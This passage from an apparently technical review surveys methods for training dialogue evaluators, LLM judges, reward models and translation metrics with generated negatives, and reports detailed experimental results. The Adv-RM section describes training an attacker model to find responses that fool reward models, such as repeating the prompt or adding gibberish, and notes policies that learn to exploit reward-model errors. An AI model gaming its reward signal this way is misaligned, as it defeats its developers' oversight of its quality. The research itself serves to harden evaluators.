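| Claude 3 alone | 0.670 / 0.620 | 0.629 / 0.617 | 0.638 / 0.642 |
| DRE with Claude 3 | 0.753 / 0.703 | 0.730 / 0.737 | 0.747 / 0.739 |

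The small model did about as well with GPT-4's negatives as with human-written ones, and came close to the much larger combined systems. On the two datasets GPT-4 had written, SLIDE did worse than GPT-4 alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has an advantage when it rates its own text. For DRE, they avoided GPT-4 as an evaluator and had native speakers revise the responses. But every result that appears in both papers is identical to three decimal places, even for BLEU. Both papers evidently use the same ratings, so DRE does not independently confirm the small model's results.

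These correlations are also easier to achieve than correlations on chatbot output, because the rated responses came from the test sets, which mixed good replies with deliberate negatives. If people gave all the good replies one rating and all the negatives another, an evaluator that only sorted responses into those two groups, with 91% accuracy, would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.82. An evaluator could therefore reach 0.73 without being able to rank one good reply above another.

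Yang and colleagues, from the same group, trained a different small model on the same negatives and collected new ratings. The model's correlations with those ratings were only 0.35 to 0.40. The choice of rated responses probably accounts for much of the difference from SLIDE. Both papers tested G-Eval, a way of prompting GPT-4, and its Pearson correlation fell from 0.641 on DailyDialog++ in SLIDE to 0.43 here. The small model did about equally well whether the bad responses in the test were random or hard, but errors in the paper's statistics make this result less encouraging. For example, the paper reports a *p*-value of 0.84 for a correlation of 0.55 on 400 responses, when the true value would be far below 0.0001.

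### GPT-4 without training

GPT-4 rejected nearly all the hard negatives in DailyDialog++ but also about a fifth of the good replies. GPT-3.5 rejected 91.0% of the negatives and twice as many good replies as GPT-4, accepting only 59.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the models' rejection of good replies to the variety of those replies, since a valid answer can be very different from the expected one.

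The prompt may have contributed. It defined hard negatives in the annotators' own terms and gave five labelled examples, which indicated what kind of trick to look for. Two of the three examples of good replies only repeated a line from the conversation, so they were a poor guide to what a good reply looks like.

GPT-4 did far worse when nobody described the fault in advance. Mendonça and colleagues took GPT-3.5 dialogues from an existing dataset. Annotators found 12 of them incoherent, and GPT-4 identified two of those 12. High accuracy on puns and borrowed keywords is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will detect the faults that language models produce.

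More recent results with LLM judges also depend heavily on the material being rated. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and LLM ratings of personalised conversations. In *StoryMI* (2026), which generates therapy dialogues, the correlations were below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness and empathy.

### The comparison nobody has made

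PNEG compares generated negatives with human-written ones for the same contexts, but measures only response selection. SLIDE and DRE measure correlation with human ratings, but neither trains separate evaluators on human-written and generated negatives for the same contexts. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both made this comparison and measured correlation with human ratings.

One experiment in DRE comes fairly close. Zhao and colleagues trained the small model only on DailyDialog++, with its human-written negatives, and used it to help three open language models rate PersonaChat and TopicalChat responses. Compared with the language models alone, this raised the Spearman correlation by an average of 0.047. Training the small model on GPT-4's negatives for the conversations being rated had raised it by 0.060. (The Pearson figures are less reliable, because eight of the nine for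 TopicalChat are exactly the same in both versions while every Spearman figure differs.)

The human-written negatives kept nearly four-fifths of the benefit even though they came from other conversations. There were also far more of them, 46,295 compared with 8,050 in each of the other datasets. The result suggests that GPT-4's negatives are a workable substitute when a developer has no human-written ones for the right kind of conversation. But because topic and quantity also differed, it doesn't show how much it mattered who wrote the negatives.

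PNEG beat BM25 in dialogue, but generated negatives have done less well in search. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025), search models trained on negatives written by language models performed worse than those trained on negatives selected by BM25 or a reranker. Nearly all the generated texts were extremely similar to the correct ones, so some may have been false negatives, and the lack of variety gave the search models less to learn from. Using a larger language model to write the negatives did not reliably help.

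For dialogue, the missing experiment would need hardly any new data. Lee and colleagues published their GPT-3 negatives for contexts that already have human-written ones, and Gupta and colleagues pooled ratings of DailyDialog replies from several chatbots. A team could train one evaluator on each set of negatives and compare how well their scores correlate with those ratings. Applying the result to current chatbots would require negatives from a newer model and new ratings of newer replies.

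## Generating contrast pairs for LLM judges and reward models

A language model can write both the better and the worse response used to train an LLM judge or reward model. The two responses can form a contrast pair, like the original and damaged code used to train CriticGPT, but no contractor has to be paid to write them.

The main difficulty is generating a response that is actually worse than the preferred one but not obviously bad. Developers have tried prompting a model to answer the wrong question, inserting errors into responses, and training a model to look for responses that fool the evaluator. They have also used a second model to check each pair.

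### Answering the wrong question

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained an LLM judge at Meta without any human preference labels. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model sorts a large collection of real user requests by type, and the researchers keep the 20,582 that call for reasoning.
2. Mixtral, an open language model, answers each request. This is the better response.
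3. Mixtral writes an altered request, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and answers that one as well as it can. This is the worse response.
4. The judge sees the original request with both responses in random order and writes 15 judgements, each with its reasoning. The program keeps one of the judgements that picked the intended winner, chosen at random. If there are none, it drops the pair.
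5. The researchers fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgements they kept. The result becomes the judge for the next round, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

For the friend at the airport, the altered request might be "My flight lands at eleven in the morning. Will the trains be crowded?" A good answer to that is "No, the rush is over by ten, so you should get a seat." This answer is on the right topic and well written, so a judge can't reject it for clumsy prose, but it doesn't say whether trains run at night.

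Wang and colleagues also tried asking for a bad answer to the original request. They tested both methods on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The judge scored 75.4% before training, 80.7% after training on directly requested bad answers, and 83.8% after training on answers to altered requests.

The table shows results from the main experiment over several rounds. Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench with the most misleading wrong answers, and MT-Bench contains people's votes between different chatbots' answers.

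| Training of the judge | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 58.9% | 77.8% |
| Generated pairs, one round | 83.9% | 69.0% | 79.0% |
| Generated pairs, five rounds | 88.3% | 84.2% | 78.9% |
| Human preference labels, one round | 85.6% | 70.0% | not reported |
| Human preference labels, four rounds | 87.0% | 77.2% | not reported |

Over five rounds of training, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose by 12.9 points, but its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose by only 1.1. The test material probably explains much of this difference. Most of RewardBench's Chat Hard category comes from LLMBar, a test set in which a language model produced some of the wrong answers by answering an altered request. The judge's training examples were made in a similar way, whereas the chatbots in MT-Bench were answering the original question.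 On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people had rated, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, so the training did help with some human judgements.

The human labels in the table also come from HelpSteer2. They are people's ratings of existing responses, so the experiment did not compare generated negatives with human-written ones. After one round of training, the human labels gave the better judge, and the generated pairs did better only after further rounds. The best of five mixes of the two sources scored 85.8%, about the same as human labels alone.

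The filter in step 4 selects reasoning for the judge to imitate, but it removes few pairs whose label is wrong. A pair stays in the training set if at least one of 15 attempts picks the intended winner. If the judge picks that winner only 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the pair still has a 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 79%, chance of staying.

### Aiming at known biases

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, started from the mistakes that judges already make. (This is a different team from the one that refilled words in dialogue replies.) They ran several judges on existing tests, looked for patterns in the errors, and settled on six biases. Judges tended to prefer:

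- longer responses
- responses with specific details, such as numbers and citations
- invented content when a request refers to a text that is missing, over a response that asks for the text
- responses that continue a text instead of doing what the request says to do with it
- responses that answer a question inside the text instead of the request about the text
- familiar facts or sayings, even when the request calls for something else

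Asking GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias worked poorly, because the answers were rarely of the right difficulty. Park and colleagues had more success asking for particular errors and letting the biases appear by themselves.

They used two methods. In the off-topic method, GPT-4 alters the request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and answers the altered version. Unlike in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the answer to the original request comes from a different source, either the weaker GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset, so the wrong answer is often the more detailed and polished of the two. In the erroneous-response method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original request but states a false fact, leaves something out, adds irrelevant material, ends too early or departs from the instructions. One sample answer describes the kookaburra accurately except for saying that it is native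 to Korea.

GPT-4 then checked that each altered request really differed from the original and that each erroneous response was really wrong. A further filter discarded any pair that both GPT-3.5 and an earlier version of the judge got right. The filters removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

Park and colleagues added these pairs to about 268,000 existing preference examples and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge. The new pairs made up only 3% of the data.

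| Test | Existing data only | With the 8,504 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 63.7% | 76.3% |
| Hand-made test of the six biases | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| Human votes on MT-Bench | 73.7% | 77.9% |

The judge gained 4.2 points on human votes, more than the one in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, although this judge was smaller and started lower. The gain was again much less than on tests full of misleading answers.

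When Park and colleagues removed the off-topic pairs, in which the rejected response answered an altered request, the judge's accuracy fell by 14 points on LLMBar but only 0.4 on MT-Bench (human and GPT-4 verdicts combined). Removing the erroneous responses instead lowered accuracy by about 4 points on LLMBar and 3.4 on MT-Bench. So the off-topic pairs mainly taught the judge to reject answers to altered requests, and the inserted errors were more useful on ordinary responses. There were also more erroneous responses than off-topic ones (5,442 compared with 3,062), which may account for some of the difference.

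The new pairs can create a bias in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected responses, so a judge could learn to score GPT-4's style lower, and Park and colleagues advise against training on these pairs alone. When they used the pairs to update a reward model, its accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.8% on RewardBench but fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on the familiar-knowledge part of the bias test. That part has only 24 comparisons, so the drop is eight more mistakes. People wrote or edited much of the bias test, but no version of the judge was trained on human-written negatives.

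### A judge for images and text

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method of *Self-Taught Evaluators* to questions about images. A single 11-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the responses, deliberately made some of them worse, and learned to judge the results, so no stronger model was involved.

How a pair is made depends on the question. For captions and other long answers, the model writes two responses, then changes details such as numbers, colours or positions in one of them. In a published example, a bustling downtown with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories becomes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15. Both descriptions are plausible, so the judge has to check them against the picture.

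Changing details works badly for questions with short answers. If the model only replaces "A" with "D", the pair contains no reasoning to compare, and the wrong option may be obvious. The model therefore answers each of these questions 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer becomes the better response, and a different answer, chosen at random, becomes the worse one.

The judge must then pick the intended winner twice, once with the responses in each order. Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs that passed, 19% at first and 43% by the fourth round. This removes verdicts that depend on which response comes first, but it also removes many of the pairs the judge finds hardest, at least until a later round.

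After four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model eight times the size. On Multimodal RewardBench, it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. On both benchmarks the judge must pick the better of two responses, so its VL-RewardBench accuracy went from well below guessing to slightly above it.

Improvement depended on which errors the training pairs contained. The altered captions directly simulate invented details, and accuracy at spotting these rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. Accuracy on safety barely changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, and Lin and colleagues point out that they never asked the model to write harmful or biased responses.

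This experiment did not include human-written negatives either. The closest comparison used the datasets' correct answers in place of the majority vote. Surprisingly, judges trained on the majority-vote pairs did better, by 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images. This was partly because more majority-vote pairs passed the filter, and the advantage shrank when both sets were the same size.

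### Flipping the label and checking the result

Many evaluators have to judge a single response on its own. For example, a small judge might check each step an AI agent takes for invented facts. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) train such a judge on both pairs and single responses, but use it only on single responses.

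They start from a labelled response, such as an answer marked "unsafe", and proceed as follows:

1. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes another response to the same request that should receive the opposite label.
2. A separate auditor, DeepSeek-R1, sees both responses and decides which one meets the criterion. It does this twice, once in each order.
3. If both verdicts match the intended labels, the pair enters the training set in both orders. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
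4. The judge trains on a shuffled mixture of single responses and pairs, and learns to write a reason before each verdict. Where possible, the reasons are ones the judge wrote itself that led to the correct verdict.

The published training-set sizes imply that about 91% of the original responses received an accepted partner. Unlike the filter in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the auditor here requires a pair to pass in both orders and is not the model being trained.

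Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately for six yes-or-no criteria: whether a response reads as AI-written, contains criminal content, is otherwise harmful, invents facts, calls a software tool with the right inputs, or is correct. They measured macro-F1. For one label, F1 combines precision *P*, the share of responses given the label that deserve it, with recall *R*, the share of deserving responses that get it:

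$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", here multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Macro-F1, average of six criteria |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single responses only | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single responses and pairs | 90.4 |

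Zangooei and colleagues tested three frontier models without training them, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best. The small judge beat it by 11.8 points, of which 9.3 came from ordinary training on single responses and 2.5 from the pairs. The frontier models were also at a disadvantage because they had no examples of how each dataset applies its labels. They did worst at recognising AI-written text, where the "correct" labels were the majority vote of five language models. Without that criterion, the small judge averages 93.6, and GPT 5.6 becomes the best frontier model at 84.1.

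Adding pairs improved the results on all six criteria, by between 1.0 points (harmful content) and 4.7 points (invented facts). However, each judge was trained only once, so the reported variation covers repeated runs of the same judge, not repeated training. The correctness test has another weakness. Each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, and one of these could be in the training data while the other is in the test data. A judge might then have trained on a generated wrong answer very similar to the real one in the test.

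### Why pairs help to fix the decision boundary

A judge that evaluates one response at a time must learn to separate responses that meet a criterion from those that don't. When the labeled responses are unrelated to each other, several different rules can fit the labels. For example, if the criterion is whether a reply answers the question, and most of the good replies in the training data happen to be short, the judge may learn to favor short replies instead.

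Imagine a simple judge that computes a raw score from both features:

$$z = a \times \text{answer} + l \times \text{length} + b$$

It accepts a reply if *z* is above zero. Now give it two replies of equal length to the same question, only one of which answers it. The difference between their scores is

$$z_1 - z_2 = a(1 - 0) + l(\text{length}_1 - \text{length}_2) + b - b = a$$

Length cancels out, so the judge can separate this pair only by giving weight to whether the reply answers the question. *b* also cancels, so a pair shows which feature should matter but not how high a score has to be for a "yes". The labels on single responses supply that cutoff. This is consistent with the results above, where pairs alone hardly improved the judge.

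Zangooei and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide how to combine the two kinds of data. An alternative is to train one judge on single responses and another on pairs, then average their weights. Prometheus 2, an open judge from 2024, worked better that way than with joint training, but its pairs came from a separate dataset. If each loss is approximated by a quadratic curve, joint training arrives at

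$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \big(wH_{\text{single}} + (1-w)H_{\text{pair}}\big)^{-1}\big(wH_{\text{single}}\,\theta_{\text{single}} + (1-w)H_{\text{pair}}\,\theta_{\text{pair}}\big)$$

Here θ is the weights each kind of training would reach alone, *w* is the share of single responses in the data, and *H* is the curvature, or how quickly the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value.

Suppose there are equal amounts of both kinds of data, and the single responses favour a length weight of 1, with a curvature of 1. The responses in each pair have equal lengths, so the pairs' curvature is 0, and a judge trained only on pairs has ended up with a weight of −1 by accident. Joint training gives (0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0) / (0.5 × 1 + 0) = 1, because the pairs affect a weight only when they contain information about it. Averaging the weights of a judge trained only on single responses and the judge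 trained only on pairs gives 0.

In the experiment, joint training beat averaging on every criterion. The averaged judges scored 81.3, 83.4 and 86.6 with shares of 25%, 50% and 75% taken from the single-response judge. The paper's theory predicts that some average should beat training on single responses alone. Since scores were still rising at 75%, a share of 90% might have done so, but Zangooei and colleagues did not try it.

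The argument depends on the two responses differing only in the criterion, and the published example doesn't fit that condition well. The request is "How do I pickpocket a stranger?" The unsafe response explains how close to stand, worded like the rules of a video game. Its generated partner refuses and offers personal safety advice instead. The two differ in length, tone and topic, so a judge could learn that refusals are safe without learning what makes an answer unsafe.

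People can also write contrast pairs. Zangooei and colleagues trace the idea to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who in 2020 had annotators make small edits that reversed an example's label. But Zangooei's team did not compare their judge with one trained on human edits. They also did not test adding the generated responses as single labelled examples, which would have shown how much of the gain came from pairing and how much from more data.

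### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

All of these methods require deciding in advance what a bad response looks like. Adv-RM, introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), instead trains a language model to find responses that a reward model overrates. This resembles paying people bonuses for writing examples that a live model gets wrong, except that the writer is a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

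The difficulty is knowing that a highly scored response is really bad when no person has read it. Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this. Write *R*<sub>1</sub> for the score from the model under attack, *R*<sub>2</sub> for the score from the second model, and *T* for the average *R*<sub>1</sub> score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

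The constant *C* makes the second case always worse than the first, so the attacker must first fool the target. The weight λ was about 10. With both reward models scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 1.5 + 20 = 21.5. A response that scores 1.5 and 1.2 gets 1.5 − 12 = −10.5. With λ = 1, the attacker could do well with good responses that the target merely scores higher than the second model does. In a simulated test, setting the weights equal cut the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%.

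The rest of the procedure turns successful attacks into training data:

1. The program keeps responses that score above *T* on the target and have an unusually large gap between the two models, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
2. It pairs each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that the target scores above average.
3. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
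4. They attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

A large gap was a useful sign of poor quality, but a small gap was uninformative. The simulated test used a strong reward model's scores in place of human judgement. The correlation between the gap and those scores was −0.70 for the attacker's responses and only −0.05 for ordinary ones.

Four people then checked attacks on three leading reward models from NVIDIA and Skywork, without knowing which method had produced each response. They agreed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model, compared with 13% to 20% for an older method that swaps words for synonyms. Each figure is based on about 50 examples. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.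 A person asked to write a subtly bad answer would be unlikely to think of any of these flaws.

Bukharin and colleagues next used the hardened reward model to train a chatbot. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot improves for a while and then gets worse as it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With Adv-RM, it kept improving for two to three times as many steps, according to language models that compared its answers to 128 prompts. In the simulated test, the chatbot's best score rose only slightly, so Adv-RM helped mainly by protecting against later decline.

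This benefit barely shows up on a standard accuracy test. The hardened model scored 83.99% on RewardBench, against 83.29% for ordinary training, and the researchers had used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep. That score alone would have given a developer little reason to use Adv-RM, which took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224.

The experiments compared Adv-RM with RRM, which adds random negatives, but not with human-written negatives. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM competitive, but training with Adv-RM was much more stable. The two methods can be combined because they cover different mistakes, just as DEB did best with both random and human-written negatives.

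Using more than about 1,000 of the attacker's responses made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the responses were too similar to one another, a problem that also affected the search models trained on generated negatives. The method also misses any flaw that both reward models share, because the second model must score the response low. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) likewise uses a reward model's own failures to choose new training examples. It reports that the resulting model was less likely to rely on superficial features and that a policy trained with it performed better.

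### Synthetic errors in translation metrics

Machine translation is useful for checking these methods because professional translators have rated many translations. Google's MetricX is a learned evaluator that predicts these ratings, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a terrible one. It missed some obvious faults, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. The rated translations contained few examples of these faults, so *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) created more using simple rules.

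| Fault | How the program makes it | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | Deletes everything | 25 |
| Gibberish | Picks random words in the right language | 25 |
| Fluent but unrelated | Takes the reference translation of another text | 25 |
| Missing content | Removes a sentence, or 20–80% of the words from the end | 5–25 |
| Missing punctuation | Removes the final punctuation mark | 1 |

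The fluent but unrelated translation amounts to a random negative. Unlike the dialogue datasets, which label every negative as bad, this one penalizes a missing full stop much less than a missing sentence. The developers also added perfect reference translations with a score of 0. They used very few synthetic examples, with one of each kind for every 100 rated translations in the first stage of training and one for every 5,000 in the second.

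The next table compares versions of MetricX trained with and without them. The upper rows show how often the metric scored a damaged translation worse than the undamaged one. The lower rows show how often it agreed with professional raters when comparing two translations of the same text.

| Test | Without synthetic examples | With synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51.43% | 94.14% |
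| Fluent but unrelated | 81.00% | 99.14% |
| Missing content | 68.75% | 96.25% |
| Missing punctuation | 83.66% | 84.97% |
| Human ratings, English to German | 61.17% | 61.75% |
| Human ratings, Chinese to English | 54.63% | 54.38% |
| Human ratings, English to Chinese | 57.43% | 57.73% |

The synthetic examples nearly eliminated three serious faults but barely changed the metric's agreement with human ratings. Juraska and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small differences in agreement are probably due to chance. The systems that people rated seldom produce empty or unrelated translations, so learning to reject them does little to improve agreement with those ratings. Fixing these faults would probably matter more if a developer used the metric as a reward, as in the Adv-RM experiments.

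Punctuation is the only fault in the table that the synthetic examples barely helped with. Juraska and colleagues made those examples by damaging reference translations, which they assumed to be perfect. Some references already had errors, so a score of 1 was too generous, and the noise from those errors obscured the small penalty for a missing full stop.

Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, still kept a small share of the same synthetic examples in both stages of training. The new metric agreed with human ratings of individual translations more often than its predecessor, by about four points for Japanese to Chinese. But it was also built on a newer language model, and the developers did not test it without the synthetic examples. *HydraQE* (2026), a metric for translated speech, uses corruptions modelled on those of MetricX. Neither version of MetricX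 was compared with one trained on deliberately bad translations written by people, although translators could presumably produce subtler errors than a program that deletes words.

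## How generated negatives go wrong and how to detect it

The synthetic examples did not harm MetricX. But in search, training on generated negatives has produced models that find almost nothing, apparently because they learned to recognise a language model's writing instead of irrelevant text. An evaluator can learn the same shortcut. Generated negatives can also be acceptable answers wrongly labelled as bad, or so vague and repetitive that a model learns very little from them.

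### Recognising the writer instead of the fault

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the *MDD-Eval* team) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to search text. The model turns a query and a document into vectors and scores the document by their cosine similarity. Training used roughly 9,000 queries from each of four datasets. The mined negatives were the 15 documents that BM25 ranked highest among those not marked as relevant. A commercial language model wrote the generated negatives after seeing the query and a relevant document.

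The table gives NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a search model for placing relevant documents high in its top ten.

| Negatives in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated, simple prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Generated, improved prompt | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
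| Mined, plus 3 from the simple prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Mined, plus 3 generated, with both remedies | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

A model whose only training negatives were generated with the simple prompt scored near zero on three of the four datasets. Adding three of these negatives to the 15 mined ones lowered the score on three datasets, and the mixture did worse than random negatives on NQ and TriviaQA.

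When a language model writes every negative and every relevant document comes from the collection, a search model can reach a low training loss just by distinguishing generated text from collection text. This doesn't help in the test, where all of the 100,000 or more documents come from the collection. A model that has learned nothing else ranks them almost at random, so the relevant document hardly ever reaches the top ten.

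In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, generated negatives did less damage. Search models trained on them averaged 0.292 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.359 for models trained on BM25 negatives. The loss function probably helped, because it also treats the documents for other queries in the same batch as negatives, so ordinary text appears among both the positives and the negatives. Random negatives may protect a dialogue evaluator in the same way.

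#### What happened during training

Zhang and colleagues trained with the InfoNCE loss. With *s*<sup>+</sup> for the similarity of the relevant document, *s<sub>i</sub>* for that of negative *i* and a constant τ, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to *s<sub>i</sub>* is *p<sub>i</sub>*/τ, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the negative's share of the denominator. So *p<sub>i</sub>* is the negative's weight in the update, much like the score *p* in a classifier. The team tracked these weights while training on the mixture of mined and generated negatives.

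| Checkpoint | Weight of a generated negative | Weight relative to a mined negative | Cosine with the relevant document's gradient | Gradient size relative to mined negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 1.10 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.25 | −0.53 | 1.22 |
| 80 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | −0.24 | 1.42 |

The weight had started at 0.058, so it fell by a factor of about 1,400. The gradients also changed direction. A useful negative changes the model in nearly the opposite direction to the relevant document, because the model has to separate the two. As the cosine moved towards zero, the generated negatives had less to do with relevance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gradients from these negatives had drifted towards detecting the source and were interfering with the search task.

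The last column is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A negative's full gradient is proportional to its weight, so a generated negative with 0.5% of a mined negative's weight should have a much smaller gradient, but the column lists a larger one. The reported sizes probably leave the weight out. If so, most of the damage must have happened early, while the generated negatives still had substantial weight. A second measurement in the paper gives different timing, with the relative weight already down to 0.008 at checkpoint 10. The weight collapses in both measurements, but the evidence for continuing interference is weaker.

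#### The two remedies

The first remedy is the improved prompt in the table, which has the language model list the requirements a document must meet to answer the query, then write a document that breaks exactly one of them. For the friend at the airport, a morning timetable for the right line would break only the requirement about time. The model can replace a name, move to a neighbouring question, or break a condition such as a date or quantity. It also receives three mined negatives, with instructions to rewrite one if possible and keep its style and flaws.

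This made the generated text look much more like the collection. Its average similarity to the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the 0.529 of mined negatives. Training on these negatives alone still failed completely on NQ and TriviaQA, so better content did not remove the shortcut.

The second remedy adds a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{extra}} = -H + \left(\sum_{i \in \text{generated}} q_i - \frac{N_{\text{generated}}}{N_{\text{generated}} + N_{\text{mined}}}\right)^2$$

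Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a negative's weight among the negatives only, and *H* is the entropy of the weights within the generated group. With 3 generated and 15 mined negatives, the target share is 3/18, or about 0.17. The squared term therefore penalises the model when the generated negatives are much easier or harder for it than the mined ones. The extra term changes only the vectors of the generated documents.

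The entropy part pushes the generated negatives' similarities together, because the entropy of three weights is highest when all three are equal. Zhang and colleagues say instead that it spreads the negatives over a range of similarities. The squared part probably does more to hide the source, but they did not test the two parts separately.

On TriviaQA, the first remedy alone scored 57.61 and the second alone 57.11. Either one recovered the loss from naive mixing, which scored 53.16, but only the combination was clearly better than mined negatives alone. Across the four datasets, the combination scored an average of 1.90 points higher than mined negatives. Using ten generated negatives per query instead of three raised the TriviaQA score further, from 59.02 to 60.65. All of these results come from one small search model, and the second remedy was tuned on TriviaQA.

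### Does the shortcut carry over to evaluators?

How well a response's source predicts its label depends on who wrote the good responses. In the PNEG experiments, people wrote the good replies and GPT-3 wrote the hard negatives, so the source partly predicted the label. The random negatives, also written by people, would have weakened that link. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Mixtral wrote both responses, so its general style didn't distinguish the good response from the bad one.

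An evaluator that does learn the shortcut may mark down every reply from the chatbot it is supposed to grade. *Lost in Speech* (2026) tested for a similar problem in detectors of invented content. In their training data, people had written all the truthful articles and a language model all the false ones. One detector flagged 35.2% of truthful Russian articles in their original form and 100% after a language model had rewritten them without changing the facts. Another flagged 58.6% of the rewritten articles but 89.3% of invented content, so it had also learned something about truth. Both detectors had scored at least as well on real articles as on synthetic ones, so a developer looking at those scores would have missed the problem.

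The shortcut can also favour machine-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested search models on human-written passages and language-model versions with the same meaning. Its measure is the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, with higher places counting more. Fine-tuning on the standard MS MARCO dataset shifted three search models' rankings towards machine-written text. The passages that people had marked as relevant in that dataset were more fluent than the rest, and so were the machine-written versions.

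The choice of negatives changed the size of this preference. The average was −0.023, nearly neutral, when the negatives were passages relevant to other queries, and −0.109 when they were only mined hard negatives. The more neutral model was also less accurate at search, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of style from that of difficulty. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, likewise found that the preference comes from training. If an evaluator's good training examples are more polished than its bad ones, it might learn to reward polish.

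*HalluPeer* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Its detectors, trained on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into peer reviews, did almost as well on errors inserted by two other language models. In a set of 1,161 real reviews, one detector found all 20 genuine errors, although its false-positive rate of 22.1% would mean about 250 false alarms. Inserting an error leaves most of the text unchanged, so a detector probably has less of the generator's style to rely on than it would in a wholly generated response.

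For reward models, developers can also look for shortcuts during training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to change the preferred response's formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. If the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses changes a lot, or the preference flips, that pair gets less weight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide, this raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is only the level of guessing. Measuring the sensitivity only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the test is meant to detect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to add pairs in which the rejected response has the superficial feature.

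### Negatives that are acceptable after all

A language model asked to make an answer worse sometimes leaves it usable. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash damage answers written by OpenAI's o3 by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or reversing a condition. In one example, a command that deletes inactive users from a database becomes one that deletes all users.

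People then checked 96 of the damaged answers. On hard prompts, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, they confirmed that 92.2% of the 64 answers were invalid. On creative writing, they confirmed only 59.4% of 32. Changing a name in a story, for example, usually still leaves a valid story. With only 32 examples, the true rate for creative writing could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, but it is clearly lower than the rate for hard prompts. Everyday conversation also allows many good replies, so the higher rate may not hold for dialogue.

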